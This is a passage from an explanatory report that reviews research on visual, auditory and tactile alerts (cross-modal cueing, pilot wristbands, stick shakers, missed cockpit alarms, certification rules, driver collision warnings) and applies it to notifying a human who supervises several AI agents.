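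The effect varied widely around that average, depending on how intelligible, loud and predictable the speech was, the language task, and the age of the readers. Zhang and Li also found more support for interference from the meaning of the words than from their sound. An agent that reads its message aloud may therefore disturb a supervisor's reading even if the supervisor decides to ignore it, whereas a chime has no words whose meaning could interfere.

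### What the pooled evidence shows

In their meta-analysis *Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions*, Wickens, Prinet and colleagues (2011) identified 29 studies in which an additional task interrupted a simulated vehicle control task. People generally did better on the interrupting task when it was presented by sound rather than by sight, but sound generally did not improve their performance on the ongoing task.

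This fits neither theory in its simple form, since multiple resource theory predicts a benefit to the ongoing task and auditory preemption predicts harm. The experiment with phone numbers may explain why. Tracking was worse with sound than with a nearby display but better than with a distant one, so an average across many layouts could be close to zero. That average is a poor guide for a designer who knows where the display will be.

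All the ongoing tasks were visual, and most office work is less continuous than steering. Looking away for two seconds may take a driver out of the lane, but it usually only makes a supervisor lose their place in a contract. In 2013 the same research group (Lu, Wickens and colleagues) published three more meta-analyses on the channel of the interrupting task, in *Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design*.

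Much of the pooled evidence on touch concerns feedback and cues within a task, not interruptions from another one. In *The benefits of multimodal information*, Prewett, Yang and colleagues (2006) compared visual feedback alone with visual feedback plus vibration or another tactile signal. They expressed the benefit as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, so a value of 0 means no difference.

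| Comparison of visual-tactile with visual feedback | Benefit (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.38 |
| Reaction time | 0.63 |
| Task performance | 0.62 |
| When people did several tasks | 0.77 |
| When workload was high | 0.84 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a *g* of 0.38 means that the average person with both kinds of feedback does better than about 65% of people with visual feedback alone. At 0.84, the figure is about 80%. The larger benefit under high workload fits Wickens's point that the choice of sense matters most when people are overloaded. *Comparing the effects of visual-auditory and visual-tactile feedback on user performance* (Burke, Prewett and colleagues, 2006), a companion analysis of 43 studies, also found that adding a second sense to visual feedback helped overall.

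Prewett, Elliott and colleagues (2012) examined 45 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance* and found that vibration improved performance when designers added it to a task or to existing visual cues. When vibration replaced visual cues, some of the benefits shrank, and others depended on how complex the information was. Vibration was an effective substitute for a visual alert but not for a visual cue that showed a direction. These findings support pairing a vibration with a written message.

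### When two signals are better than one

A redundant signal sends the same information through two or more senses. When a chime accompanies a written message, only the alert is redundant, because the chime doesn't convey what the message contains. If the agent also reads the message aloud, the content is redundant too.

Sending an alert through two senses at once works well. In simple laboratory tasks, people press a button 20 to 80 milliseconds sooner in response to a light when a sound accompanies it, but that difference is too small to matter in an office. The more useful benefit is that one signal can get through when the other fails. If a supervisor misses 20% of icons and 10% of vibrations, and the misses are unrelated, they will miss both signals for only 2% of alerts. The real figure is probably higher, because someone absorbed in a difficult clause may overlook both.

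In the 29 studies that Wickens and colleagues combined, redundant sound and text made people more accurate but slower to respond on tasks that involved verbal communication. Redundancy also helped with alerting and with finding where something was. People were probably slower because they used both versions, for example by listening to the end of a message before checking it against the text. This would catch mistakes, but it takes longer than reading the text once.

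Redundancy also worked less well when the visual part of the message was far from the ongoing task. People may feel obliged to look at the text even when they have already heard everything they need, and so lose the main advantage of sound, which is that they can keep looking at the task.

In *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance*, Helleberg and Wickens (2003) had 15 flight instructors fly a simulator while watching for other aircraft. The pilots received air traffic control instructions of different lengths by voice, as text or both ways. A later study, *Auditory, visual and bimodal data link displays* (2013), considered these results alongside its own and another earlier set. Together, they favoured text, or text with voice, over voice alone. Voice alone was better only for how long pilots kept their heads up, and only slightly.

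The later study found no significant effect of where the text appeared, which conflicts with the strong effect of distance in the phone-number experiment. The ongoing task may explain the difference. A pilot can often choose a quiet moment to glance at a message, but a student correcting a constantly drifting cursor tracks it less accurately with every glance away.

The changed bank details are a good candidate for a redundant message if the supervisor is working quietly, because a wrong decision would be expensive and two minutes is long enough to hear the warning and then check the figures on screen. During a call, the spoken version would compete with the colleague's voice, as speech did with the recording in Latorella's simulator. In that case, the agent could make only the alert redundant, with a vibration and an icon, and leave the message as text.

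## Can a signal in one sense direct attention in another?

A vibration can announce a written message and, if it comes from one side of the body, also show the supervisor which way to look. A signal in one sense that directs attention to something perceived through another is called a cross-modal cue. Its usefulness to a supervisor with several screens depends on how reliably it directs their attention.

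### The spatial cueing experiment

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz found that he could identify letters in one part of a briefly lit display if he first turned his attention there without moving his eyes. The review chapter *Cross-Modal Spatial Cueing of Attention Influences Visual Perception* (2012) describes the standard experiment that psychologists developed from this in the 1970s.

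A person looks at a mark in the middle of a screen. A cue, such as a flash, appears on the left or the right. After a short interval, a target appears on the same side as the cue (a *valid* cue) or on the opposite side (an *invalid* cue), and the person responds as quickly as possible. Some versions add a *neutral* cue, which favours neither side.

The cueing effect is the average response time after invalid cues minus the average after valid ones. Suppose people respond in 350 milliseconds after a valid cue, 370 after a neutral one and 400 after an invalid one. The cueing effect is then 50 milliseconds, because a valid cue saves 20 and an invalid cue adds 30. Without neutral trials, an experimenter can't tell how much of the effect comes from each.

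Researchers also vary how often the cue is on the same side as the target. With two sides, a cue that is right half the time gives no information about where the target will appear, so any effect must be involuntary. If the cue is right 80% of the time, people also have a reason to follow it deliberately. In *Cueing Visual Attention to Spatial Locations With Auditory Cues*, Kean and Crawford (2008) measured how quickly people moved their eyes to a target after a sound. Their eyes moved faster to targets on the sound's side, and this advantage was greatest when 80% of targets appeared there. But the advantage was the same when 20% of targets appeared there as when 50% did, which suggests that a sound attracts the eyes even when it is usually misleading.

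### Which senses direct which?

In the cross-modal version, the cue might be a sound and the target a light. Early attempts with sounds as targets often failed, partly because people can detect a sound without locating it. Researchers therefore asked people to judge the target's position. In one common design, the cue comes from the left or right, and the person says whether the target is high or low. The cue's side doesn't reveal the answer, so faster responses to targets on that side are better evidence that attention has moved there.

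Charles Spence and Jon Driver used this design in 1997 and found that sounds directed attention to lights, but not the reverse. For some time, researchers took this as evidence against a single attention system shared by all the senses. *Cross-Modal Spatial Cueing of Attention Influences Visual Perception* reports that later work found a simpler explanation. A visual cue sped up responses to a sound from the same spot, but not to one 14 degrees above or below it. A flash seems to focus attention too narrowly to help with a sound some distance away.

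Sebena (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged the position of sounds better when their gaze followed a visual cue. However, the experiment could not separate the effect of attention from that of moving the eyes.

A vibration can direct attention to a light or sound, and vice versa. Lloyd, Merat and colleagues summarise experiments in which a sound or light helped people judge more quickly and accurately whether a vibration shortly afterwards on the same side was continuous or pulsed. A vibration likewise sped up judgements about lights and sounds on its side. According to *The Spatial Resolution of Crossmodal Attention*, the gains in simple tasks are small, roughly 30 milliseconds for a tactile cue to a visual target and 20 for an auditory one, but are likely to be larger in complex settings, where people can't give the target most of their attention.

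A faster response doesn't prove that people perceive the target better, because a cue could also make them readier to respond. To address this, McDonald and colleagues, whose experiments the 2012 chapter reviews, asked people whether a faint light had appeared, then marked its possible location with a pattern so they didn't have to guess where it would have been. People were better at telling whether the light had been there if an uninformative sound had come from the same side. In another experiment, when two lights appeared at the same moment, people judged that the one on the sound's side had come first 79% of the time. That may partly reflect a habit of choosing the cued side when in doubt, but the first result is hard to explain that way.

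### From the laboratory to busier tasks

Some of these effects disappear or reverse in more complicated settings. *Crossmodal spatial and temporal links in attention* (Sarter, 2007) reports two studies in which people drove through hostile territory in a military simulation while signals on the left or right informed them of threats. A cue on the same side as the target helped only when the cue was a sound and the target was visual. When a vibration preceded a sound, people responded faster if the two were on opposite sides, the reverse of the laboratory finding. *Crossmodal attention applied*, a short book on driving, also warns about the gap between simplified experiments and noisy surroundings full of meaningful signals.

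The best interval between cue and target is uncertain too. The laboratory experiments with touch used intervals of 150 to 300 milliseconds. In Sarter's simulations, people detected more targets and responded faster when the cue came more than 500 milliseconds ahead. But after a long interval, people can respond more slowly to a target on the cued side, because attention is slow to return to a place it has recently left. This effect is called inhibition of return.

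An agent could avoid the problem by starting the cue when the message appears and leaving the message on screen. The cue and target also started together in three experiments closer to a supervisor's work.

### A buzz on the shoulder

In *Interruption Management*, Hopp, Smith and colleagues (2005) gave 61 students the demanding task of identifying aircraft on a central screen and deciding whether to warn them, fire on them or leave them alone. Every 20 to 70 seconds, a question about two gauges appeared for 10 to 20 seconds on a screen to the left or right. The side screens were slightly behind the students, who had to turn their heads to see them.

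The 32 students in the control group had to remember to check the side screens. The other 29 wore a vest with a pager motor in each shoulder, and the motor on the same side as the waiting question buzzed for about a second.

The students with the vest attempted 94% of the questions, compared with 86% in the control group. In a session of 45 questions, they missed about three instead of six. They also gave correct answers sooner, after 5.92 seconds on average instead of 6.74. The two groups had similar error rates on the gauges, did equally well with the aircraft and reported similar workloads.

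The students rated the buzzes as helpful and not very annoying. In the vest group, 71% said they usually finished what they were doing before turning to the question. The cue therefore left them some control over when to switch, which a supervisor needs to finish a sentence or clause.

The experiment is good evidence that a buzz works better than having to remember to look. It is weaker evidence for directional cues, because no group received a buzz without a direction. A single motor in the middle of the back might have produced much of the benefit. Hopp and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare touch with visual or auditory cues.

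### Finding a target on three screens

*Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues* (Hancock, Mercado and colleagues, 2013) compared two kinds of cue. Sixty cadets at the US Military Academy watched three screens at once. They had to spot messages from one sender in a chat room on the left, a particular route marker in a driver's view in the centre, and new symbols on a map on the right. Each scenario lasted about five minutes and contained 15 targets, five on each screen.

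Every cadet completed one scenario without cues, one with tactile cues, one with auditory cues and one with both. The tactile cue was a half-second buzz from a belt, felt at the navel for the centre screen and on the left or right side of the torso for the others. The auditory cue was a half-second tone from a speaker under the correct screen. The table gives the averages. The cadets rated their own workload, and a lower rating is better.

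| Cue | Response time (seconds) | Misses | False alarms | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 35.6 |
| Touch | 1.94 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 24.6 |
| Sound | 2.12 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 23.1 |
| Touch and sound | 1.93 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 21.3 |

All three kinds of cue reduced the cadets' workload and made them around 1.3 to 1.5 seconds faster. That is many times the gain in simple laboratory tasks, probably because the cadets did not have to search three screens. They preferred having both cues.

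The data only loosely support Hancock and colleagues' suggestion that touch contributes speed and sound contributes accuracy. Response times did not differ significantly between touch, sound and combined cues. Sound, alone or with touch, significantly reduced misses and false alarms compared with no cue, while touch alone did not. But when touch and sound were compared directly, they did not differ significantly on either kind of error.

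The laboratory was quiet, and every cue was correct, so a cadet could have done well by waiting for a cue and checking the screen it indicated. An agent's flags will be less dependable, and a supervisor on a call can't listen for tones as easily.

A buzz on the left can apparently stand for "the left screen" without matching the screen's exact position. The cadets benefited even though the side motors were a quarter-turn around the body from the navel and the side screens were only 22.5 degrees from straight ahead. However, Gray, Spence and colleagues (2013) advise that two signals about the same event should not point to different places.

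### Does the vibration move attention or prepare a response?

Driving experiments suggest that a directional vibration may help partly by preparing the person's response. In *Using spatial vibrotactile cues to direct visual attention in driving scenes* (2005), Cristy Ho, Hong Tan and Charles Spence asked people to watch a rapid stream of characters while road videos played. When people felt a vibration on the stomach or back, they had to check the road ahead and the rear-view mirror for a car closing in fast, then brake or accelerate. They responded 66 milliseconds faster when the vibration matched the car's direction than when it came from the opposite direction, and their error rate was 6.8 percentage points lower.

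But braking was usually the right response to a buzz on the stomach, and accelerating was usually the right response to a buzz on the back. The cue could have prepared drivers to press the correct pedal without directing their visual attention.

*The differential effect of vibrotactile and auditory cues on visual spatial attention* (Ho, Tan and Spence, 2006) tested this by changing the response. The approaching car's number plate turned red or blue, and people pressed one of two buttons to report the colour. The cue still matched the car's location 80% of the time, but its direction no longer suggested which button to press.

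With 16 participants, the direction of the vibration made no significant difference. In a later experiment, 10 other people instead heard a car horn from a loudspeaker in front of or behind them. They responded 89 milliseconds faster when the horn came from the correct direction than when it came from the wrong one (928 versus 1,017 milliseconds). The effect was larger for cars in the mirror (129 milliseconds) than for cars ahead (50 milliseconds).

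Ho, Tan and Spence think distance is the most likely explanation. The brain seems to treat the space close to the body differently from the space beyond it, so a vibration on the skin may not readily direct attention to a car outside. The horn and the car were both in that farther space.

The groups were small, and a non-significant result from 16 people can't rule out a modest effect. Every target came with a cue, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vibration helped people simply by alerting them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a buzz on the left automatically improves what someone sees on the left.

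A buzz that only prepares a supervisor to respond may be enough if the response is to turn towards the correct screen. It could be harmful if its direction also favours a particular button. For example, buzzing the left wrist when "approve" is on the left of the screen might make a hasty approval slightly more likely. The experiments didn't test this, but an easy precaution would be to avoid arranging the approval buttons along the same left-right axis as the cues.

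### When a cue misleads or goes unnoticed

A wrong cue that sends someone to search the wrong screen can delay them by much more than the 89 milliseconds in the horn experiment. Suppose a correct cue saves *b* seconds compared with no cue, a wrong one adds *c* seconds, and the cue is correct with probability *p*. The cue saves time on average only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, so *p* must exceed *c* / (*b* + *c*). The tactile cue saved Hancock's cadets about 1.5 seconds. If a wrong cue added three seconds, the cue would have to be correct more than two-thirds of the time to save time on average. The three seconds are an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the harm to the ongoing task.

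Changing the channel can also slow people down. In *The cost of expecting events in the wrong sensory modality*, people judged whether lights, sounds and vibrations came from the left or right. When 75% of the signals used one sense, people responded more slowly to signals in the others. The delay was greatest when they had to shift attention away from touch. A supervisor who has learned to expect a buzz may therefore be a little slower to react to an unexpected chime.

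The cause of the delay when signals switch senses is disputed. *Processing time not modality dominates shift costs in the modality-shifting effect* attributes it to differences in how quickly people identify the signals rather than to the change of sense itself. Either way, the delay in such simple judgements is probably too short to matter for a payment that goes out in two minutes. It gives an agent a small reason to keep its alerts in the same sense, but not to keep using touch when the supervisor has taken off the wristband.

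A more serious problem is tactile change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a vibration when another stimulus interrupts it. *Tactile Change Blindness in an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Task* (Lu and Sarter, 2014) studied it in 20 people who monitored nine simulated drone videos. Vibrating motors on their backs formed a grid that matched the layout of the videos. In each 8.5-second trial that included vibration, one part of the grid pulsed, and the participant had to report whether the pulses became stronger.

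Without an interruption, people detected 85% of the changes when this was their only task and 96% when they also searched the videos for soldiers and tanks. Detection fell to 48% when a brief burst from all the motors coincided with the change, and to 52% when the burst came from only some of them. The participants knew that changes would occur and had practised detecting them, so surprise does not explain the drop.

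Interruptions on the screen did not impair the detection of tactile changes, and vibrations did not impair the detection of visual ones. But the visual changes were very obvious, because the whole background of a video became about 18 times brighter. Participants might have detected a small icon less reliably.

Lu and Sarter advise designers to allow for unexpected vibrations from vehicles or movement. They also cite earlier work in which pressing a button or turning a steering wheel was enough to hide a tactile change. If a wristband uses the strength of its vibration to show importance, a supervisor who is typing, or whose phone buzzes just as the pulse changes, could miss the shift from weak to strong. If a routine flag becomes urgent, the agent would do better to stop the vibration and start a new alert, preferably with a visual signal as well.

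### A supervisor with several screens

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so applying them to an office is an inference. Suppose the supervisor has the contract on the centre screen, the payments agent on the left and the other three agents on the right. When the bank details change, a short buzz on the left shoulder or wrist could accompany a message on the left screen. The supervisor could finish a sentence on the call and then turn to the correct screen.

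Saving a second and a half would matter little when the supervisor has two minutes to spare. The larger benefit would be that the supervisor notices the flag and doesn't have to search several windows for it, so the cue should lead to the message itself, not just to the screen where the agent is running.

Direction would be less useful for identifying the agent. A buzz on the right could come from any of three agents, and assigning each one its own place on the body would require the supervisor to learn a code. It would be simpler for the buzz to indicate the screen and the text to name the agent. The system would also have to track the windows' positions, because a cue becomes wrong when the supervisor drags a window to another screen. On a laptop with one display, a buzz without direction would be enough.

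When the supervisor is working alone, a speaker beside each screen could indicate where to look. During a call, sound would compete with the colleague's voice, so touch is the better choice despite doubts about how well it guides vision. The question about dollars or euros probably shouldn't have a directional cue in either channel, since the cue would draw attention away from the contract to a message that can wait.

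## What have tactile warnings achieved in cockpits?

An airliner's automation can change modes, or ways of working, without a command from the pilots. For example, it may level off at a programmed altitude, or drop some of its own protections when a sensor fails. A few letters on the main flight display show which mode is active. A pilot who misses a change may keep expecting the aircraft to do something it has stopped doing. Sarter describes such missed changes as a major problem in the coordination of crews and automation. Pilots miss them partly because the notices require focal vision and have to be read one at a time.

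Supervisors of AI agents can face the same problem. One of the database agents might finish copying customer records and begin deleting duplicates, with only a new line in its log to show the change. In cockpits, Airbus aircraft play a "triple-click" sound when a mode changes without a command, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). But pilots already have to listen for radio calls and other alarms, so touch is an attractive alternative.

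### A buzz when the mode changes

Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested a vibrating wristband with 21 flight instructors, who averaged more than 600 flying hours. The instructors flew a desktop simulator of a modern aircraft while its automation made changes they had not commanded. They had to report these changes and watch for other events, such as nearby traffic. Their flying tasks ranged from almost none, with the autopilot on, to managing the automation. A third of the instructors got alerts about the changes only from the standard display, a third only from the wristband, and a third from both.

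Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that pilots with only the display noticed 83% of the changes, while both groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the wristband responded to one kind of change in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about a second sooner.

The wristband helped most when pilots were busiest. Sarter adds that it did not worsen their performance on other tasks, such as following the flight path and spotting traffic. Multiple resource theory would predict this for a simple tactile signal during visual work.

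Both vibration groups noticed close to 100% of the changes, so the experiment can't show whether a vibration works better with a visual notice than without one. Each group had only seven pilots. They knew they would have to report changes, so pilots on an ordinary flight might miss more of them. No group heard a sound, so the results show that a vibration is more noticeable than a few letters on a display but not whether it is more noticeable than a chime.

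Pilots sometimes missed the wristband's vibration while that arm was busy, for example moving a control. Sarter also warned that vibration from the aircraft could mask the signal. Offices don't have that vibration, but supervisors' arms are often busy. Wearing the band on the arm that doesn't use the mouse would help, except when the supervisor is typing.

The wristband also indicated the type of mode change, with a buzz on the inner wrist for one type and on the outer wrist for another. Pilots confused the two in 7 of 168 cases, or about 4%. In a related experiment, Nikolic and Sarter used colour at the edge of pilots' vision to distinguish the same two changes. Pilots confused them once in 576 cases, but they missed many of the visual signals. Vibration was therefore better at getting pilots' attention, though colour was slightly better at identifying the change once they had noticed it.

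Tactile codes based on location become less reliable as the number of locations grows. Gilliland and Schlegel (1994), in *Tactile Stimulation of the Human Head for Information Display*, tested taps on the head as a way to warn pilots of threats. People detected every tap, but they identified its position correctly 93% of the time with six possible positions and only 47% of the time with twelve. A code that gives each AI agent its own location might work for a supervisor with four agents, but would probably fail with a dozen, even if the supervisor felt every signal.

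### Warnings in the control itself

Aircraft already have a tactile warning for one serious danger, the stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose by pushing the control column forward. A *stick shaker* is a motor that shakes the column as the aircraft approaches a stall. Some aircraft, such as the Lockheed F-104 fighter, also have a *stick pusher*, which automatically pushes the column forward.

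A shaking column has several advantages over a buzz elsewhere on the body. Flying by hand hid some of the wristband's vibrations, but it makes a shaking column easier to feel because pilots are already holding it. The shaking also comes from the control the pilot needs to move. It resembles buffeting, the natural shaking that disturbed air can cause near a stall. Because it has only one meaning, pilots don't have to remember a code.

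Even so, the shaking doesn't show which way to move the column, and a pilot can notice it and still do the wrong thing. When the stick shaker activated on Colgan Air flight 3407 in February 2009, the captain pulled the column back. The aircraft stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave his inappropriate response to the stick shaker as the probable cause.

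Many modern aircraft have lost much of the feedback that pilots once felt through the controls. Van Baelen (2020), in *Haptic feedback for flight envelope protection*, explains that when cables and pulleys connect the stick to the control surfaces, pilots can feel any limit the automation imposes. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors read the stick's position and computers move the surfaces, so the pilot gets no feedback through the stick unless the designer adds motors to it.

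The crash of Air France flight 447 in June 2009 shows why this might matter. A sensor failure switched the aircraft, a fly-by-wire Airbus A330, to a mode with weaker protection against stalling. The pilots misread the situation, pulled back on the stick and stalled the aircraft. The failure had also removed the usual visual indication of an approaching stall, and another alert at first masked the audible warning. The accident report concluded that an additional visual signal would have helped the crew correct their misunderstanding. Van Baelen argues that the additional signal could be tactile instead. It is impossible to know whether a tactile signal would have saved the flight, and the Colgan crash is a reason for caution.

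### Three ways to make a limit tangible

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried to restore this feedback for *flight envelope protection*, in which computers keep the aircraft within safe combinations of speed and load on the wings. The computers can override a pilot's input without changing how the stick feels. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) compares three designs that let pilots feel the limits through the stick.

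The first design combined vibrations with forces. The stick ticked once when the aircraft left the safe range, shook at low speed, stiffened as a limit approached, and in some cases moved towards the position the pilot needed. Eleven professional Airbus pilots used it in a simulator while dealing with ice on the wings and with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. It did not significantly change their performance, safety margins or workload, although they believed it made them more aware of the aircraft's state. The team then added a display that explained the signals and tested it with 16 Airbus pilots. The display helped them understand the feedback but did not measurably improve their flying.

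The second design used only vibration, partly because pilots had liked the tick. The vibration was uneven, so that it seemed to push the stick in the direction of the correct response. Twenty-four private pilots flew a difficult course with windshear eight times, four with the vibration and four without it. They lost an average of 286 metres of height with it and 294 metres without, a negligible difference.

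The vibration did not help pilots the first time they used it, which matters because a pilot may first feel such a warning in a real emergency. Pilots who started with it seemed to learn faster over the following runs, and they did not get worse when the researchers turned it off. Van Baelen and colleagues therefore recommend it for training, but the evidence for this is weak because the statistical analysis did not confirm the faster learning.

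In the third design, the stick resisted movements towards the limit and moved towards the correct position. The researchers compared 12 pilots who used this design with 12 who had no feedback and with the 12 from the previous experiment who had started with vibration. These are the results for each group's first run.

| | No feedback | Vibration | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average height lost (metres) | 394 | 400 | 316 |
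| Standard deviation (metres) | 194 | 106 | 108 |

The force feedback appears to have saved 78 metres compared with no feedback. With 12 pilots in each group and such varied results, the standard error is about 64 metres, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A separate safety measure combined how far and how long the aircraft exceeded its limiting angle to the air. On this measure, force feedback did significantly better than vibration, but its advantage over no feedback was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.1).

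The pilots also came to depend on the force feedback. When the researchers turned it off after four runs, the pilots' performance immediately got worse. Van Baelen and colleagues conclude that such a system must always be available, and suggest that a visual or audible signal could alert pilots when it fails. They also note that all the pilots had been given a detailed explanation beforehand, so the tests do not show whether an unexpected force or vibration would startle someone.

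These results suggest different roles for signals that alert people and signals that guide their actions. Like the vibration, a wristband can only alert a supervisor, who still has to work out what to do. The nearest office equivalent to a stiffening stick might be an approval button that takes a longer press when a supplier's bank details have changed. If the Delft results carry over, supervisors could come to rely on that resistance and approve payments too readily without it.

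### Which way is down?

A tactile display can also give pilots information continuously. On the ground, people can stand upright with their eyes closed because they can feel in their skin, muscles and joints how their weight is distributed. In an aircraft, acceleration disturbs these sensations, so a pilot in cloud may feel level while the aircraft is turning and descending.

A US Navy team led by the researcher Angus Rupert developed the Tactile Situation Awareness System. The pilot wears a vest of small vibrating devices, and the position of the vibration on the torso shows the direction of the ground. A version for helicopters signals sideways drift. In demonstration flights in the 1990s, pilots used the system to fly manoeuvres without seeing outside and to help hold a hover when their view was restricted. The flights showed that pilots can use directional vibrations in a moving aircraft,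 but they involved only a few pilots, so they are weaker evidence of how much the system would improve safety in ordinary service.

In earlier experiments on continuous control, reported in *Evaluation of tactual displays for flight control*, people made considerably larger tracking errors with a tactile display than with a visual one. But the tactile display interfered much less with other tasks that required a lot of looking around. The researchers attributed the larger errors to how they had coded the information, not to touch itself, so a better code might narrow the gap.

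Drone operators in some ways resemble office supervisors more than pilots do, because they sit on the ground and feel none of the aircraft's motion. In Lu and Sarter's drone simulation, people missed about half of the changes in an ongoing vibration when another burst interrupted it. This matters more for a display that vibrates continuously than for an alert that begins from stillness, like the buzzes in Sklar and Sarter's experiment. A supervisor's wristband should therefore stay still most of the time instead of vibrating constantly to show an agent's progress.

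### Alarms that pilots don't hear

Busy pilots often fail to notice clearly audible alarms, despite sound's reputation as the channel nobody can overlook. Psychologists call this *inattentional deafness*. It occurs when another task, usually a visual one, takes up so much attention that the person never notices the sound. It differs from masking, in which another noise makes the sound hard to hear.

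*Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* reports an experiment in which 28 general aviation pilots made two simulated landings, one with windshear and one without. An alarm sounded during both. All 28 pilots noticed it on the landing without windshear, but 11 (39%) did not report it or respond appropriately during the windshear. Only three of those 11 had already heard the alarm on the easier landing, which suggests that hearing an alarm once in a calm setting makes it easier to notice later.

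Recordings of brain activity suggest that pilots miss at least some alarms because they don't notice them, not because they hear them and decide that the windshear is more urgent. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots in a moving simulator missed 58% of alarms on a difficult flight. Their brains responded more weakly to the missed alarms, even at an early stage of perception. The pilots who missed the most alarms had tended to favour sight over hearing in an earlier test. Working memory did not predict the misses.

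Pilots also miss audible alarms in real aircraft. In *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018) had 13 pilots fly a small aeroplane for about an hour while an instructor set them difficult tasks, such as responding to a simulated engine failure. The pilots' headsets played about 900 short chirps, of which about 180 were alarms they had to acknowledge by pressing a button. They detected 62% of the alarms on average, with individual scores from 35% to 84%. Their own estimates of their scores were off by about 13 percentage points on average, so asking people how many alerts they miss is unreliable.

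That experiment probably overstates how often pilots miss alarms. Callan and colleagues excluded five other participants, and one reason for exclusion was missing too few alarms to analyse. The alarms were also frequent and had no bearing on the flight, so the pilots had good reason to put flying first.

People miss more sounds when there are more different ones to listen for, as well as when their workload is high. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people listened for a target tone during a simulated aviation task. With no other mental work, they missed 0.5% of the targets when there was one tone, 1% when there were two different tones and 24% when there were three. With three tones and a high workload, they missed 69%. A supervisor whose agents each have their own set of chimes may therefore miss many of the chimes, even if each one is easy to recognise in a quiet room.

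One possible remedy is to change the sound. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tested whether harsh, rough alarms capture attention better under high workload and, according to its title, found that they do. Such a sound might suit an aircraft in danger, but it would disturb everyone nearby in an open-plan office.

Another remedy for missed alarms is touch. People in Sklar and Sarter's busiest condition missed almost no vibrations, which is encouraging, but their tasks and signals differed from those in the alarm experiments, so this result shouldn't be compared directly with the 39% or 58% of alarms missed there. Callan and colleagues point out that inattention can impair other senses too, citing Murphy and Dalton's finding that a demanding visual task can make people miss a vibration. A vibration is therefore a useful addition to a sound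 or a visual signal, but it can't guarantee that a busy person will notice.

### What the certification rules require

From 1977 until January 2011, the main US rule on cockpit alerts for large aircraft covered only the colours of warning lights. The FAA noted in its review that the rule did not deal with sounds, vibrations or several alerts at once. It justified the revised rule by saying that alerts combining sight, sound and touch were more effective than coloured lights at alerting crews and helping them make decisions.

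The current rule, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), allows any combination of visual, audible and tactile signals to meet the two-senses requirement for warnings and cautions. The accompanying guidance links that requirement to the need for immediate awareness. The research on missed mode changes and unheard alarms also supports using two senses, because it shows that pilots can miss a signal in either of the two channels cockpits use most.

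The rule permits tactile alerts but does not require them. A light and a sound are enough, and the FAA guidance lists combinations of these as the typical choices. The guidance also allows a tactile alert to replace one of them, so a stick shaker can provide one of the two required sensory cues. For the most time-critical warnings, the tactile signal has to be distinctive and both pilots have to feel it.

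Europe's equivalent specification, CS 25.1322, has the same two-senses requirement. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) proposes changes to the European text and guidance on crew alerts, in a package of 20 items. The agency describes the package's subjects as mature and non-controversial, so it is unlikely to move away from the two-senses principle.

People can miss an alert even when it uses two senses. An icon and a chime would satisfy a two-senses rule, but a supervisor who is reading a contract during a call might notice neither. The US rule partly addresses this by also requiring that crews be able to detect and understand alerts in all foreseeable operating conditions, including when there are several alerts. By that standard, a vibration would be a better second signal than the chime for this supervisor.

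The rules also cover what happens after the crew notices an alert. Crews must be able to acknowledge a warning or caution and silence it, unless it has to be continuous, and the alert must stop when the problem does. If a crew member clears a written message while the problem remains, the system should let them recall it, according to the guidance. When several sounds are due at once, one should normally finish before another begins, but a more urgent alert must interrupt if waiting would make the crew respond too late. The guidance recommends a similar order of priority for tactile alerts, which a supervisor would need if all four agents shared one wristband.

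## What have tactile warnings achieved in road vehicles?

Carmakers use tactile warnings both to alert drivers who are steering, for example when the car ahead slows suddenly, and to call back drivers who have let the car drive itself and turned to something else. Drivers who are steering already know the speed, the lane and the traffic, and often only have to brake. Those called back may be halfway through a film and have to work out what is happening on the road before acting. Supervising AI agents is usually more like the second case, because the supervisor is absorbed in other work, such as a contract, when the payments agent needs a decision.

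### Warning a driver who is steering

Experiments on collision warnings often use *time to collision*, which is the distance between two cars divided by how fast that distance is shrinking. If one car is 30 metres behind another and travelling 10 metres per second faster, the time to collision is three seconds.

In *Comparison of Driver Brake Reaction Times to Multimodal Rear-End Collision Warnings* (Scott and Gray, 2007), 16 people followed a car on a simulated country road while listening to music. The car in front braked at unpredictable moments without showing brake lights. Warnings began when the time to collision fell to five seconds for half the drivers and three seconds for the rest. Each driver was tested under four conditions: a red dashboard light, a tone, a belt that buzzed against the stomach, and no warning.

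Drivers braked sooner with any of the warnings than with none, and soonest on average with the buzz. Scott and Gray conclude that touch captures attention better than sight or sound, but among the warnings, they report a reliable difference only between touch and sight. No differences were reliable in the group warned at three seconds, although it had only eight drivers.

Biondi, Strayer and colleagues (2017), in *Advanced driver assistance systems*, tested collision warnings on 22 students who followed a simulated car that repeatedly slowed from 65 to 30 miles per hour. When the time to collision fell below five seconds, the students heard a tone, felt a vibration on both palms, or got both warnings. In half of the drives, they also chatted with a friend on a hands-free phone. The table gives the average times across all drives and the distance a car covers in each time at 65 miles per hour.

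| Warning | Time to brake (seconds) | Distance covered (metres) | Urgency rating (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 51 | – |
| Vibration | 0.88 | 26 | 7.9 |
| Tone | 0.80 | 23 | 9.1 |
| Both | 0.63 | 18 | 9.9 |

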